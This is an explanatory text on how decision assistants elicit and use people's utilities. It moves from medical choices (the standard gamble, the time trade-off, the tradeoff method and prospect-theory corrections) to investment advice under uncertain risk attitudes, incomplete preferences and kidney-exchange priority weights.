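In the standard gamble, she chooses between ten years with the pain for certain and a gamble that gives her ten years in full health with probability $p$ and immediate death otherwise. The interviewer varies $p$ until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at $p = 0.85$, her condition scores 0.85. This is the same kind of indifference probability as in the basement example, so if her preferences meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, 0.85 is her utility for living with the pain.

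A surgeon offers Clara an operation with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death. Its expected utility is 0.80. An assistant using the time trade-off compares this with 0.70 and recommends the operation, while one using the standard gamble compares it with 0.85 and advises against surgery. They would disagree about any operation with a success rate between 70% and 85%.

Clara's answers may be consistent, since she may be willing to give up three years of life but not to risk all ten. The score of 0.70 also assumes that she values every year equally. If each year were worth 5% less to her than the one before, seven healthy years would be worth about 75% of ten healthy years, and the score would be about 0.75. The standard gamble avoids this assumption because both of its good outcomes last ten years, but its score depends on how she treats the stated probabilities.

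### Converting one scale into the other

An assistant whose model comes from thousands of time trade-off answers does not have to discard it. Let $v(x)$ be the score of outcome $x$ when it is certain. If $v$ ranks the outcomes correctly, there is always an increasing function $g$ for which

$$u(x) = g\big(v(x)\big),$$

because two outcomes with the same $v$ are equally good and must have the same utility. The answers about certain outcomes provide $v$ for every state of health, so the gambles only have to reveal $g$. If $g$ has a simple shape, a few gambles are enough.

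One common choice is an exponential curve:

$$g(v) = \frac{1-e^{-kv}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

A positive $k$ means the person is more cautious than $v$ alone would suggest, and as $k$ approaches zero the curve becomes a straight line. Clara's answers give $g(0.70) = 0.85$, so $k$ is about 1.68. The assistant can now convert her time trade-off scores into utilities, even for conditions where she has never considered a gamble. A condition with a score of 0.40 has a utility of about 0.60, so she should want at least a 60% chance of success before risking her life to cure it. A second gamble can test the curve. If she insists on 75% for that condition, the exponential shape is wrong for her and the assistant needs a more flexible one.

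Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, explain what it can mean to convert judgements about certain outcomes into choices between risky ones. In their example, someone finds three oranges for certain as good as an even chance of eight oranges or none. The gamble gives four oranges on average, so by the usual definition this person is risk-averse. But if going from no oranges to three matters as much to him as going from three to eight, then three oranges are halfway between none and eight on his scale of value. He therefore values the gamble at exactly the average of the values he places on its two outcomes, and Dyer and Sarin call him relatively risk-neutral.

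Their measure compares the curvature of the two scales. The usual measure of risk aversion is $r(x) = -u''(x)/u'(x)$, which is larger the more quickly utility flattens out. Dyer and Sarin define $m(x) = -v''(x)/v'(x)$ in the same way for strength of preference. A person is relatively risk-averse where $r$ is greater than $m$, and relatively risk-seeking where it is smaller. If $r_v$ is the curvature of $g$, measured in the same way, then

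$$r(x) - m(x) = v'(x)\,r_v\big(v(x)\big).$$

The two measures can give opposite results. Someone who judges gambles by average money is risk-neutral in the usual sense. But if each further euro matters less to him than the last, he is relatively risk-seeking, because he accepts gambles that are worth less to him, on average, than a guaranteed payment he could have instead.

The exponential curve corresponds to a constant $r_v$. Bouyssou and Vansnick prove that $g$ must be exponential or linear if raising the value of every outcome of a gamble by the same amount always raises the value of its certainty equivalent by that amount. They mention a 1983 study by Krzysztofowicz in which an exponential curve could link the two scales for many participants. However, Dyer and Sarin show that assuming a constant $r_v$ restricts the choice of $u$ and $v$. Analysts often make both exponential, but if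 their constant curvatures differ, $g$ cannot also have constant curvature.

Whether $g$ measures Clara's attitude to risk depends on what 0.70 measures. The time trade-off resembles a method that Dyer and Sarin discuss, in which people say how much money they would pay for an improvement, except that here they say how many years of life they would give up. These amounts measure strength of preference only if the value of the money or years does not depend on the outcome they are exchanged for, and if each unit is worth as much as the next. If later years matter less to Clara, some of the bend in $g$ comes from that and the rest from her dislike of risk. The assistant can choose an operation for her without separating the two.

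### Are strength of preference and utility the same thing?

Some theorists have argued that judgements about certain outcomes need no conversion to apply to risky choices. In Dyer and Sarin's account, John Harsanyi held that preferences among gambles should depend only on how strongly a person feels about the outcomes, while Daniel Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn rejected this because comparisons of certain outcomes contain no information about risk. Allais opposed expected utility theory but maintained that if a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function existed at all, it would have to be the scale of strength of preference.

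Bouyssou and Vansnick show that Allais's claim doesn't follow. When every gamble has a certainty equivalent, the two scales coincide if and only if the certainty equivalent of each even-chance gamble is halfway between its two outcomes in strength of preference. With the exponential curve above, Clara would find about three healthy years for certain as good as an even chance of ten healthy years or immediate death. Her utility would therefore measure strength of preference only if the first three years mattered as much to her as the other seven. She might say that they do, but the axioms of expected utility don't require it. *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* gives a similar condition for outcomes that depend on an uncertain event. How much better one outcome is than another if the event happens must not depend on what the person would have got if it had not.

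The experiments mostly support using two scales. Bouyssou and Vansnick report that most studies that measured both in the same people found large differences between them, and that participants who had to explain the differences gave reasons specific to risk. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* measured both in 253 farmers in two consecutive years, using decisions about uncertain prices, and also found that the two were distinct.

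However, the measurements are unstable. In a study by McCord and de Neufville that Bouyssou and Vansnick review, the gap between strength of preference and utility was about as large as the gap between two utility functions obtained from the same people with different questions. Bouyssou and Vansnick suspect that the interview partly creates the preferences it is supposed to measure. They still consider both scales useful for giving advice, as long as the person accepts the principles behind them.

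### A method in which the probabilities cancel out

If different questions about gambles give different utilities, it may be because people don't take the stated probabilities at face value. In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe (1996) designed the tradeoff method, which still works if they don't. Despite its name, it is quite different from the time trade-off.

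In their main experiment, participants imagined that they had one of two diseases and had to choose an operation before anyone could find out which. Each operation would give them a certain number of years in normal health:

| | If it is disease 1 | If it is disease 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common operation | 5 years | 6 years |
| New operation | 2 years | $Y$ years |

The new operation gives a patient with disease 1 three fewer years of life, so it must give a patient with disease 2 enough extra years to compensate. The participant names the $Y$ that makes the two operations equally good. If she says 11 years, the researcher replaces the 6 in the table with 11 and asks again. $Y$ must now exceed 11 years by enough to compensate for the same three-year loss, and the participant might say 17. Two more rounds give five lifetimes, $x_0$ to $x_4$, starting at 6 years.

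To see why these lifetimes are equally far apart in utility, let $w$ be the weight that the participant gives to disease 2. It may be the true probability, a mistaken belief or a distorted version of either. The first two answers mean that

$$w\,[u(x_1)-u(x_0)] = (1-w)\,[u(5)-u(2)],$$
$$w\,[u(x_2)-u(x_1)] = (1-w)\,[u(5)-u(2)].$$

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal too, and dividing by $w$ gives

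$$u(x_2)-u(x_1) = u(x_1)-u(x_0).$$

The researcher can therefore assign the five lifetimes utilities of 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1 without knowing $w$. Suppose two people value every year equally. One gives disease 2 a weight of one half and answers 9, 12, 15 and 18. The other gives it a weight of one third and answers 12, 18, 24 and 30. Their answers differ, but both sequences rise in equal steps, so the researcher correctly concludes that utility is a straight line for both.

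This also avoids the problem from the quarantine example, where an observer could not separate the official's beliefs from her preferences. The interviewer can use an event such as "the surgery succeeds", or tell the patient that something will "probably" happen, as long as the patient gives it the same weight in every question. The outcomes must also keep the same order within each gamble, since in cumulative prospect theory the weight depends on rank. The lifetimes in the sequence must be all gains or all losses for the patient. If she expects to live another 20 years and regards anything less as a loss, a sequence from 6 to 31 years crosses her reference point, and the method no longer gives the right spacing.

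Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on 54 students and medical residents. They dropped 13, some because their answers were inconsistent or incomplete and four because no lifetime was long enough to compensate them in the last question. The average answers of the other 41 were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The steps grow from 5.3 to 8.4 years, so an extra year adds less utility to a long life than to a short one.

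Twenty of the participants also answered questions like the standard gamble. They compared each of the three intermediate lifetimes in their sequence with a gamble between the longest lifetime and 6 years, and named the probability of the longest lifetime that made the two options equally good. Under expected utility, these probabilities should have been 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The averages were 0.54, 0.70 and 0.88. Fourteen of the 20 gave probabilities above the predicted value for all three lifetimes, and nobody gave probabilities at or below it for all three. So a standard gamble can give a much higher utility than the tradeoff method for the same person and outcome.

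A parallel experiment asked 36 participants about investments whose returns depended on an election. According to the tradeoff method, utility flattened out about as much for money as it had for years of life. The participants' gamble answers were also too high, but less so (0.36, 0.56 and 0.79). Wakker and Deneffe conclude that people depart further from expected utility when their lives are at stake. An analyst with only the gamble answers would have concluded that utility flattens out much faster for life than for money.

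They suggest that the answers were high because people overvalue a guaranteed outcome and because, when people have to answer with a probability, they focus more on probabilities and therefore on the risk. The order of the questions may also have contributed, since the tradeoff questions always came first and the gambles last. The tradeoff method's questions are more complicated than a standard gamble, and a mistake in one answer carries over to all the later ones. Researchers can check for mistakes by repeating the sequence with a different loss in place of the three years.

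For Clara, the assistant can combine the tradeoff method with the time trade-off. She has said that ten years with the pain are exactly as good as seven healthy years, so the two have the same utility. The assistant can use the tradeoff method to measure the utility of different numbers of healthy years, then read off the utility of seven. It then has $g$ without having asked her about any stated probabilities.

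### Whether to correct a patient's answers

Often the analyst has only standard gamble answers and must decide whether to correct them. With an exponent of 0.61, Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula turns a probability of 0.85 into about 0.65. If Clara weights probabilities this way, the 0.85 chance of full health at which she was indifferent counted as only about 0.65 to her, so her corrected utility for living with the pain is about 0.65. With its 80% chance of success, the operation is now better than living with the pain, and the advice changes back to having it.

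Clara herself would still refuse the operation if she made the choice in her usual way, because the same formula turns 80% into 61%, which is less than 0.65. The correction therefore leads the assistant to recommend an operation she would turn down.

*Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) defends such corrections. Decision analysts use expected utility both to work out what a client should do and to interpret her answers. The second use assumes that she already chooses as the theory recommends. People often don't, as shown by the different utilities obtained from methods that should give the same one. Leaving the answers uncorrected is therefore also an assumption, and a doubtful one. The paper corrects for both probability weighting and loss aversion, using prospect theory's estimates. In its experiment, this removed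 the discrepancies between gamble questions that people answered with a probability and those they answered with a certain outcome.

Agreement between two methods is a good sign, but both could be wrong. Wakker and Deneffe's averages allow a rough comparison with utilities that do not depend on probability weighting. The last two columns show the results of applying Tversky and Kahneman's estimates to the average gamble answers. The final column also assumes that people treat the certain outcome as their reference point, so the gamble's worse outcome is a loss and counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

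| Utility from the tradeoff method | Gamble answer | Corrected for weighting | Corrected for weighting and loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Both corrections bring the utilities closer on average to those from the tradeoff method, but neither reproduces them. The full correction is best for the lowest utility but overshoots for the highest, where it does slightly worse than no correction. This is only a rough check, since it applies the formulas to averages across 20 people. For Clara, adding loss aversion would lower the corrected utility from 0.65 to about 0.57, so the two corrections would lead to opposite advice on an operation with a 60% chance of success.

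The estimates also describe typical participants in experiments, and Clara may not be typical. If she takes probabilities at face value, her utility is 0.85. An assistant that corrects it to 0.65 and recommends the operation leaves her 0.05 worse off on her own scale, which is as bad for her as a five-percentage-point increase in her risk of death.

Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, objects to the correction even when prospect theory describes the person perfectly and expected utility is the right standard of rationality. Defenders of the correction can say that they respect the patient's goals and only correct how she pursues them. Thoma first doubts that the utility function in prospect theory isolates how much a person values the outcomes. Her second objection applies even if it does. Suppose that 0.65 is exactly how much Clara values life with the pain. Using this number as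 her utility assumes that she should maximise average value, with no aversion to risk. But under expected utility theory, she can also be relatively risk-averse, in Dyer and Sarin's terms, with a value of 0.65 and a utility of 0.85. Thoma argues that how cautiously people pursue what they value is up to them, so corrections should be rarer and smaller.

This objection is strongest when the assistant has only one answer about a gamble, which, as in the robot's case, cannot show whether the patient weights probabilities. It is weaker when the patient's answers at different probabilities contradict each other, since no utility function can then fit them all. Some philosophers would not correct even contradictory answers, because they consider certain kinds of probability weighting rational.

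The two sides agree more in practice than in theory. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend their formula only when discussing the inconsistencies with the client is impossible, and Wakker and Deneffe also want clients to resolve inconsistencies themselves. An assistant could tell Clara that her answers conflict, describe the risk as 20 deaths in 100 operations, and ask again. If she still refuses because she does not want to gamble with her life, the assistant has no good reason to replace her 0.85 with a number based on other people's average mistakes.

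### When length of life and health interact

So far, Clara's possible outcomes have differed mainly in one respect at a time, but many treatments affect both how long patients live and how healthy they are. If a developer scores length of life and health separately and adds the scores, this can work perfectly for outcomes that are certain but fail for probabilistic forecasts.

Consider two treatments, each with two equally likely results:

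| | First result (50%) | Second result (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 20 years in good health | 2 years in poor health |
| Treatment B | 20 years in poor health | 2 years in good health |

Both treatments give a 50% chance of a long life and a 50% chance of good health. If utility is the sum of a score for years and a score for health, the treatments have the same expected utility, whatever the scores are. But a patient may well prefer A, because a long life is worth more to her if she is in good health. Another may prefer B, because it rules out the worst result, a short life in poor health.

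Suppose three patients all consider a year in poor health half as good as a healthy year. They rank certain outcomes by the equivalent number of healthy years, $x$, which is 20 or 1 for treatment A and 10 or 2 for treatment B. They differ only in how they convert healthy years into utility:

| Utility | Average for A | Average for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 10.5 | 6 | A |
| $\ln x$ | 1.50 | 1.50 | Indifferent |
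| $-1/x$ | −0.53 | −0.30 | B |

All three patients rank certain outcomes by years multiplied by quality. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so a model that adds scores would fit all their choices between certain outcomes. But the average of that sum is the right basis for choosing between treatments A and B only for the second patient.

Decision analysts distinguish two ways in which length of life can be independent of health. It is preferentially independent if the patient ranks different lengths of life the same way in every state of health. This fails if she considers some state worse than death, because she would then want fewer years in it. Length of life is utility independent of health if she also makes the same choices between gambles on length of life in every state of health. Comparisons between outcomes that are certain can test only the first condition.

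If years and health are each utility independent of the other, a standard result gives the utility function the form

$$u = a\,u_Y + b\,u_H + c\,u_Y u_H, \qquad a + b + c = 1.$$

Here $u_Y$ is 0 for 2 years and 1 for 20, and $u_H$ is 0 for poor health and 1 for good. The last term represents the interaction. The expected utility is $1/2$ for treatment A and $(a+b)/2$ for treatment B, so A's is higher by $c/2$. This means $c$ is positive for a patient who prefers A and negative for one who prefers B. Adding separate scores is correct only for a patient who is indifferent between the two. To measure $c$, an interviewer can vary the chance of the good result in treatment A until the patient finds the treatments equally attractive. If that chance is 40%, $c$ is 0.2.

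Utility independence can also fail for a patient whose choices between certain outcomes look regular. If Clara's exponential curve extends to longer lives, an even chance of 2 or 20 years is worth about 5.8 certain years to her in good health and about 7.9 in poor health. She always prefers more years and better health, but her caution about length of life depends on her future health, so the formula with $a$, $b$ and $c$ does not fit her. The conversion $u = g(v)$ still works because it applies $g$ after $v$ has combined years and health.

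## Investment advice when the client's attitude to risk is only partly known

Measuring a person's utility for every outcome takes many questions, and a client who wants help with her savings may answer only a few. Those answers can be enough for an adviser if every utility function that fits them leads to the same portfolio, or to portfolios that she would find almost equally good.

Suppose Dora is investing her savings for five years, and every portfolio on offer will leave her with 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 euros. Her adviser can set the utility of 20,000 euros to 0 and the utility of 60,000 euros to 1, so the only unknown is $m$, the utility of 40,000 euros.

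### What each answer rules out

If Dora is risk-averse, she would rather have 40,000 euros for certain than an even chance of 20,000 or 60,000, so $m$ is at least 0.5. The adviser then offers her a choice between 40,000 for certain and a gamble that pays 60,000 with a 75% chance and 20,000 otherwise. She takes the certain amount, so $m$ is at least 0.75. When the adviser raises the chance of 60,000 to 90%, she takes the gamble, so $m$ is at most 0.9.

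With more possible amounts, the unknown is a whole curve, but each answer still rules out some curves. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, name Armbruster and Delage among the first to combine such answers with conditions on the curve's shape. If $\mathcal U$ is the set of utility functions that remain, the adviser looks for the portfolio $x$ with the best worst case:

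$$\max_{x}\ \min_{u \in \mathcal U}\ \mathbb E\big[u(\text{final wealth under } x)\big]$$

The inner step finds the remaining utility function under which a portfolio does worst, and the outer step picks the portfolio whose worst result is best. A risk-averse client's utility curve is concave, meaning that it flattens out as wealth rises. Among all concave curves that pass through given points, the lowest one joins the points with straight lines. A computer therefore only has to search over the heights of a few points, even though there are infinitely many possible functions. The client's answers and the conditions on the curve's shape are linear inequalities in those heights.

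The shape conditions can matter as much as the answers. Suppose a new portfolio could leave Dora with 50,000 euros. If the adviser knows only that she prefers more money to less, 50,000 may be worth no more to her than 40,000, so its utility could be as low as 0.75. If she is also risk-averse, its utility is at least 0.875, halfway between 0.75 and 1.

### Worst case and regret

Dora's adviser can offer three portfolios. Their expected utilities are linear in $m$, so the adviser only needs to compare them at the two ends of the remaining range. A portfolio's regret at each end is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best portfolio there. The last column gives the larger of the two regrets.

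| Portfolio | Chance of 20,000 / 40,000 / 60,000 | Expected utility if $m = 0.75$ | Expected utility if $m = 0.9$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 0% / 100% / 0% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Balanced fund | 7% / 60% / 33% | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Stocks | 20% / 0% / 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The worst-case rule chooses stocks, because their expected utility is 0.80 whatever $m$ is, while that of the other two could be lower. It chooses them despite the risk of a bad market because it takes the worst case only over Dora's possible preferences. A bad market is weighted by its probability, like any other outcome in the forecast.

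Minimax regret, the main alternative, chooses the portfolio whose largest possible regret is smallest:

$$\min_{x}\ \max_{u \in \mathcal U}\ \Big[\max_{x'} EU_u(x') - EU_u(x)\Big]$$

It recommends the balanced fund. If $m$ is 0.9, stocks would leave Dora 0.10 worse off than bonds, while the balanced fund can leave her at most 0.03 worse off. The worst-case rule leaves out this comparison because it scores each investment separately from the others she could have chosen.

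Another weakness of the worst-case rule is that its choice can depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of each utility function. Suppose the adviser sets the utility of 40,000 euros to 1 instead of the utility of 60,000. This divides the first column of expected utilities by 0.75 and the second by 0.9. Bonds now score 1 in both columns, while stocks score 1.07 and 0.89. The rule switches from stocks to bonds, although nothing about Dora has changed. Rescaling a single utility function doesn't change how it ranks the options, but the worst-case rule compares scores from different functions. Minimax regret does too, so it can also switch, although it still picks the balanced fund in this example.

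Certainty equivalents avoid the problem because they are amounts of money. Armbruster and Delage also formulated a version of the worst-case rule that uses them. Bonds are worth exactly 40,000 euros to Dora. If $m$ is 0.9, the other two portfolios are worth less to her, so this version recommends bonds.

### Which question to ask next, and when to stop

The adviser can calculate that stocks are best if $m$ is below about 0.78, the balanced fund from there to 0.825, and bonds above that. So there is no point in asking Dora whether $m$ is closer to 0.75 or 0.77, because she should buy stocks in either case. There is also no point in asking about a gamble with a 95% chance of 60,000, because her earlier answers imply that she would take it.

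A good next question is whether she prefers a certain 40,000 to an 82.5% chance of 60,000, because her answer will halve the remaining range. If she takes the certain amount, bonds are best and the adviser can stop. If she takes the gamble, the balanced fund is worse than her best option by at most 0.02, which is as bad for her as moving two percentage points of probability from 60,000 to 20,000. The adviser can stop if that loss is acceptable. Otherwise, one more question with a probability near 0.78 will settle whether she should buy stocks.

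Gilbert, Benabbou and colleagues, in *Incremental Decision Making Under Risk with the Weighted Expected Utility Model*, use the same approach for clients who violate expected utility. Their model has two unknown functions, $u$ and $w$, and values a lottery $p$ at

$$V(p) = \frac{\sum_x p(x)\,u(x)}{\sum_x p(x)\,w(x)}.$$

If $w$ is constant, this is expected utility. Otherwise, the weight on each probability depends on the amount of money attached to it. This lets the model fit most people's answers to Kahneman and Tversky's questions about winning 3,000 or 4,000. With one pair of functions in the paper, a certain 3,000 dollars scores 4.2 and an 80% chance of 4,000 scores 4.0. When the chances of winning are a quarter as large, the preference reverses, with a 25% chance of 3,000 scoring 0.18 and a 20% chance of 4,000 scoring 0.25.

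The computer starts with the lottery that has the best worst-case value, then finds the challenger, which is the lottery that might beat it by the most. It finds the least certain part of these two lotteries' values and asks a question that halves this uncertainty whatever the client answers. It stops when the challenger's possible advantage falls below a level set in advance. The computer uses an upper bound on that advantage because calculating the largest regret exactly would be much harder. It may therefore ask more questions than necessary, but it will not stop too early if the client's answers are correct.

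To separate $u$ from $w$, Gilbert and colleagues add two outcomes, one worse than anything the client could really get and one better. Questions involving the bad outcome give information only about $u$, and questions involving the good one give information only about $w$. The client must first name two exact indifference probabilities, which the computer uses to scale her later answers. If she names 0.85 where 0.80 would be accurate, every later bound on $u$ is about 42% too high. Such errors are likely, because Wakker and Deneffe's participants named probabilities well above those implied by their other answers.

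### Rank-dependent utility

Rank-dependent utility also allows for probability weighting. It works like cumulative prospect theory without the reference point. If $x_1$ is the best outcome, $x_2$ the second best and so on, the value of a lottery is

$$V = \sum_i \big[w(p_1 + \dots + p_i) - w(p_1 + \dots + p_{i-1})\big]\,u(x_i).$$

Here $w$ is a function of probability, not money. So when Dora chose a certain 40,000 over a 75% chance of 60,000, she showed only that $m$ is at least $w(0.75)$, and the adviser knows neither number. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula and their parameter estimate for gains, her first two answers put $m$ between about 0.57 and 0.71 instead of between 0.75 and 0.9.

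This affects the advice. The balanced fund has a 7% chance of ending at 20,000 euros, and the formula makes Dora treat it as 24%. Minimax regret then recommends bonds instead of the balanced fund. (Whether an adviser should follow a client's probability weighting or correct for it is the same dispute as in Clara's case.)

Learning the utilities and the weighting function $w$ at the same time is hard because they are multiplied together. The balanced fund, for example, is worth $w(0.33) + [w(0.93) - w(0.33)]\,m$ to her. If the adviser knew either one, each answer would give a linear inequality in the other. The tradeoff method measures utility without knowing $w$, by asking questions in which the weights cancel out. The adviser can then use ordinary lottery questions to narrow down $w$ at the probabilities that matter for the available portfolios. Gilbert and colleagues cite a 2016 procedure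 by Perny and others that elicits rank-dependent utility step by step.

In the weighted model, a coin toss between two portfolios is never better than both of them, so the adviser only has to compare the portfolios themselves, but under rank-dependent utility the client may prefer the coin toss to either portfolio.

### When the client gives a wrong answer

So far, each answer has permanently ruled out some utility functions. Suppose Dora's true $m$ is 0.85, but she misreads the first question and picks the gamble with a 75% chance of 60,000. The adviser concludes that $m$ is at most 0.75, finds that stocks are best for every remaining value, stops asking questions and recommends stocks. It calculates a maximum possible loss of zero, but Dora loses 0.05 compared with bonds.

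Chen and Liu cite evidence that people's risky choices are consistent only about 75 to 85% of the time. A Bayesian adviser therefore gives each utility function a probability and updates it after each of the client's answers, so that no single answer can rule a function out.

Suppose the adviser thinks that 0.75 and 0.9 are equally likely values of $m$, and that Dora follows her true preference 80% of the time. The adviser asks her the question with the 82.5% chance, and she takes the certain amount. The probability that $m$ is 0.9 rises from 50% to 80%, the average $m$ rises to 0.87, and the adviser recommends bonds. If she later gives the opposite answer to the same question, the two values are equally likely again.

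The adviser can also calculate whether a question is worth asking. Without asking, the best portfolio has an average expected utility of 0.825. If Dora takes the certain amount, the best portfolio's average rises to 0.87. If she takes the gamble, the adviser recommends stocks, at 0.80. The two answers are equally likely, so the average after asking is 0.835. The question is therefore worth 0.01 to her, the same as a one-percentage-point higher chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst. If answering would bother her more than that, the adviser should stop asking. Like the worst-case rule, these averages combine scores from different utility functions, so they depend on how the adviser scales those functions.

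### Estimating the curve by maximum likelihood

Chen and Liu's method needs no prior probabilities. It finds the utility function and noise level $\sigma$ that together make the client's answers most probable. It uses the pairwise comparison model with expected utilities as scores and divides their difference by $\sigma$, so a larger $\sigma$ means more random answers. Chen and Liu assume only that the utility curve rises, is concave, has a slope below a fixed limit, and runs from 0 to 1, whereas many earlier methods assume a particular formula for utility, such as a power curve. They also set a minimum for $\sigma$.

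Only the utilities of amounts that appear in the questions affect the fit. The computer estimates $\theta_j = u(y_j)/\sigma$ for each such amount $y_j$ and joins the points with straight lines. If $p_j^k$ is the probability of $y_j$ in the lottery that the client chose in question $k$ minus its probability in the one she rejected, the quantity to maximise is

$$-\sum_k \log\Big[1 + \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j^k\,\theta_j\Big)\Big].$$

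The conditions on the curve keep the problem convex, as it is for the ordinary pairwise comparison model. Since the utility of the largest amount is 1, its $\theta$ equals $1/\sigma$. Dividing the other $\theta$ values by this one gives their utilities.

The method assumes risk aversion, so it fits risk-seeking clients badly. If a client always prefers a gamble to receiving its average payoff for certain, no concave curve gives her choices a higher total expected utility than the options she rejected. Chen and Liu prove that the best fit then has infinite noise, which amounts to treating her answers as random even though they are perfectly consistent. By contrast, if one permitted curve explains every answer, the estimated noise falls to the minimum set by the analyst.

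The main theoretical result concerns how fast the estimate improves. If the questions are varied enough and involve $N$ evenly spread amounts, the error after $K$ answers is of the order

$$\frac{1}{N} + \sqrt{\frac{N}{K}}.$$

The first term comes from joining the points with straight lines, and the second from noisy answers. If the amounts stay the same, halving the second term takes four times as many answers. Repeating a question reduces the noise in its answer, but it cannot reveal a utility that the other questions leave undetermined. Chen and Liu suggest working in rounds. In a round with $N$ amounts, the adviser asks $N-1$ questions that are as different from each other as possible, then one that introduces a new amount. Starting from 5 amounts, completing the round with 10 amounts takes 45 questions in total. Completing the round with 20 takes 200 questions about lotteries, which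 few clients would answer.

The full bound also contains a constant that depends on the assumed minimum noise. With Chen and Liu's simulation settings, this constant is above $10^{86}$. The theorem therefore shows that the error shrinks, and how fast, but an adviser cannot use it to work out how accurate an estimate is after any realistic number of answers.

Chen and Liu report that adding the shape conditions made elicitation more efficient in simulations. Their simulated client has a risk-averse utility function for amounts up to 100,000 dollars, but $\sigma$ is 10, while utilities only run from 0 to 1. Even when the difference in utility between two lotteries is as large as possible, she chooses the better one only about 52.5% of the time. In one sample question, she chooses a 45% chance of 3,800 dollars over a lottery with a 30% chance of 42,500 dollars and a 40% chance of 50,200 dollars.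 She is much less consistent than real people seem to be, so the simulations test the method under extreme noise and are a poor guide to how many questions a real client would have to answer.

The method then recommends the portfolio with the highest expected utility on the estimated curve. Chen and Liu prove that this portfolio is robust to errors in the client's answers and to estimation error, but both results are narrow. In the first, the random error has the same distribution for every portfolio, so it shifts all their scores equally and cannot affect which one is best. The second covers all concave curves that pass through the estimated points. The straight-line curve is the lowest of these, so it already represents the worst case. This result does not cover errors in the points themselves.

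The type of question, as well as noise, can affect how cautious a client looks, as O'Donoghue and colleagues found for choices and prices. The model treats errors as random and centred on the client's true preference. If a type of question makes everyone look too cautious, asking more questions of that type will produce a more precise estimate of the wrong curve. An adviser can check for this by asking different types of question and comparing the resulting curves.

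### A client who cannot compare two portfolios

Dora may hesitate because she has not decided which of two purposes for the money matters more, rather than because she misreads questions. Her $m$ is 0.9 when she thinks of the money as a deposit for a flat, which 40,000 euros would just cover, and 0.75 when she thinks of it as savings for retirement. In that case the adviser has the same two utility functions as before, but further questions about lotteries will not eliminate either of them.

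Her preferences violate completeness, the first of the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. Economists have studied such preferences since Robert Aumann's work in 1962. In 2004, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that if a person's preferences meet the other conditions, with a suitable form of continuity, a set of utility functions can represent them. She likes portfolio A at least as much as portfolio B exactly when

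$$EU_u(A) \ge EU_u(B) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ in the set.}$$

If the functions disagree, Dora has no preference between stocks and bonds, which is different from finding them equally good. Suppose the chance that stocks will reach 60,000 euros rises from 80% to 81%. If she had found the two equally good before, she would now prefer stocks. But with the flat in mind she still prefers bonds, by 0.90 to 0.81, so she still cannot say which is better overall.

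A questionnaire that forces the client to choose will hide her indecision. She might pick at random whenever the chance of 60,000 is between 75% and 90%, and Chen and Liu's model would probably fit her answers with a single $m$ of about 0.825 and a lot of noise. The adviser could find out more by letting her answer "I can't decide" and asking why.

The reason to accept such gaps is that nothing in Dora's situation requires her to measure security and ambition on a common scale. An adviser who insists on a single number may create a preference she did not have. The usual objection is that incomplete preferences can cost her money, but she can avoid this by refusing any trade that leaves her with something worse than what she gave up earlier. Suppose she holds bonds, cannot compare them with stocks, and agrees to swap. She cannot compare stocks with the same bonds minus a 100-euro fee either,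 so she may agree to swap back and end up 100 euros poorer. Under this rule she would refuse the second swap, and an adviser can keep track of her earlier holdings for her.

A more practical objection is that the adviser still has to recommend something, since leaving the savings in a current account is also an investment decision. The set of utility functions can at least exclude any portfolio that is worse than another under every function in it. For example, a fund that scored 0.77 and 0.86 would lose to the balanced fund whether Dora buys a flat or saves for retirement. All three of the original portfolios survive this test. Minimax regret would pick the balanced fund, a sensible compromise between her two purposes, but the preference for a compromise comes from the rule rather than from Dora. The adviser should show her how each portfolio would serve each purpose and let her choose.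 If she asks the adviser to decide, it can use minimax regret, as long as it does not record the result as her preference and use it to predict her next choice.

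## Kidneys and self-driving cars: choices that put different people at risk

Dora was investing her own money, so any loss would have been hers. A kidney exchange or a self-driving car determines who benefits and who bears a risk, and often nobody has asked the people affected. Designers of these systems need to know how people want risks to be distributed among others, but most of the available data come from comparisons that leave out the risk.

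### From choices between patients to priority weights

Many patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but incompatible. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors. An algorithm searches for the swaps that allow the most transplants, and several sets of swaps may tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, developed a way to break these ties according to people's moral judgements.

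The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online which facts about a patient a policy should consider. Age came up most often (the instructions had mentioned it as an example), followed by health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then chose between eight imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before the diagnosis, and had either no other serious illness or skin cancer in remission. Each participant judged all 28 possible pairs.

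Freedman and colleagues fitted the pairwise comparison model in a form that uses positive weights $w$ instead of scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}, \qquad w_i = e^{s_i}$$

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94% of his comparisons and has a weight of 1. An otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission has a weight of 0.24, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission has a weight of 0.003.

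These weights are a poor measure of what a transplant is worth. The seven lower weights add up to only 0.48, so an algorithm that maximised total weight would save one patient of the top type over one of each of the other seven. Participants never expressed that preference, because they only compared one patient with another. Freedman and colleagues therefore use the weights only to choose among sets of swaps that allow the maximum number of transplants.

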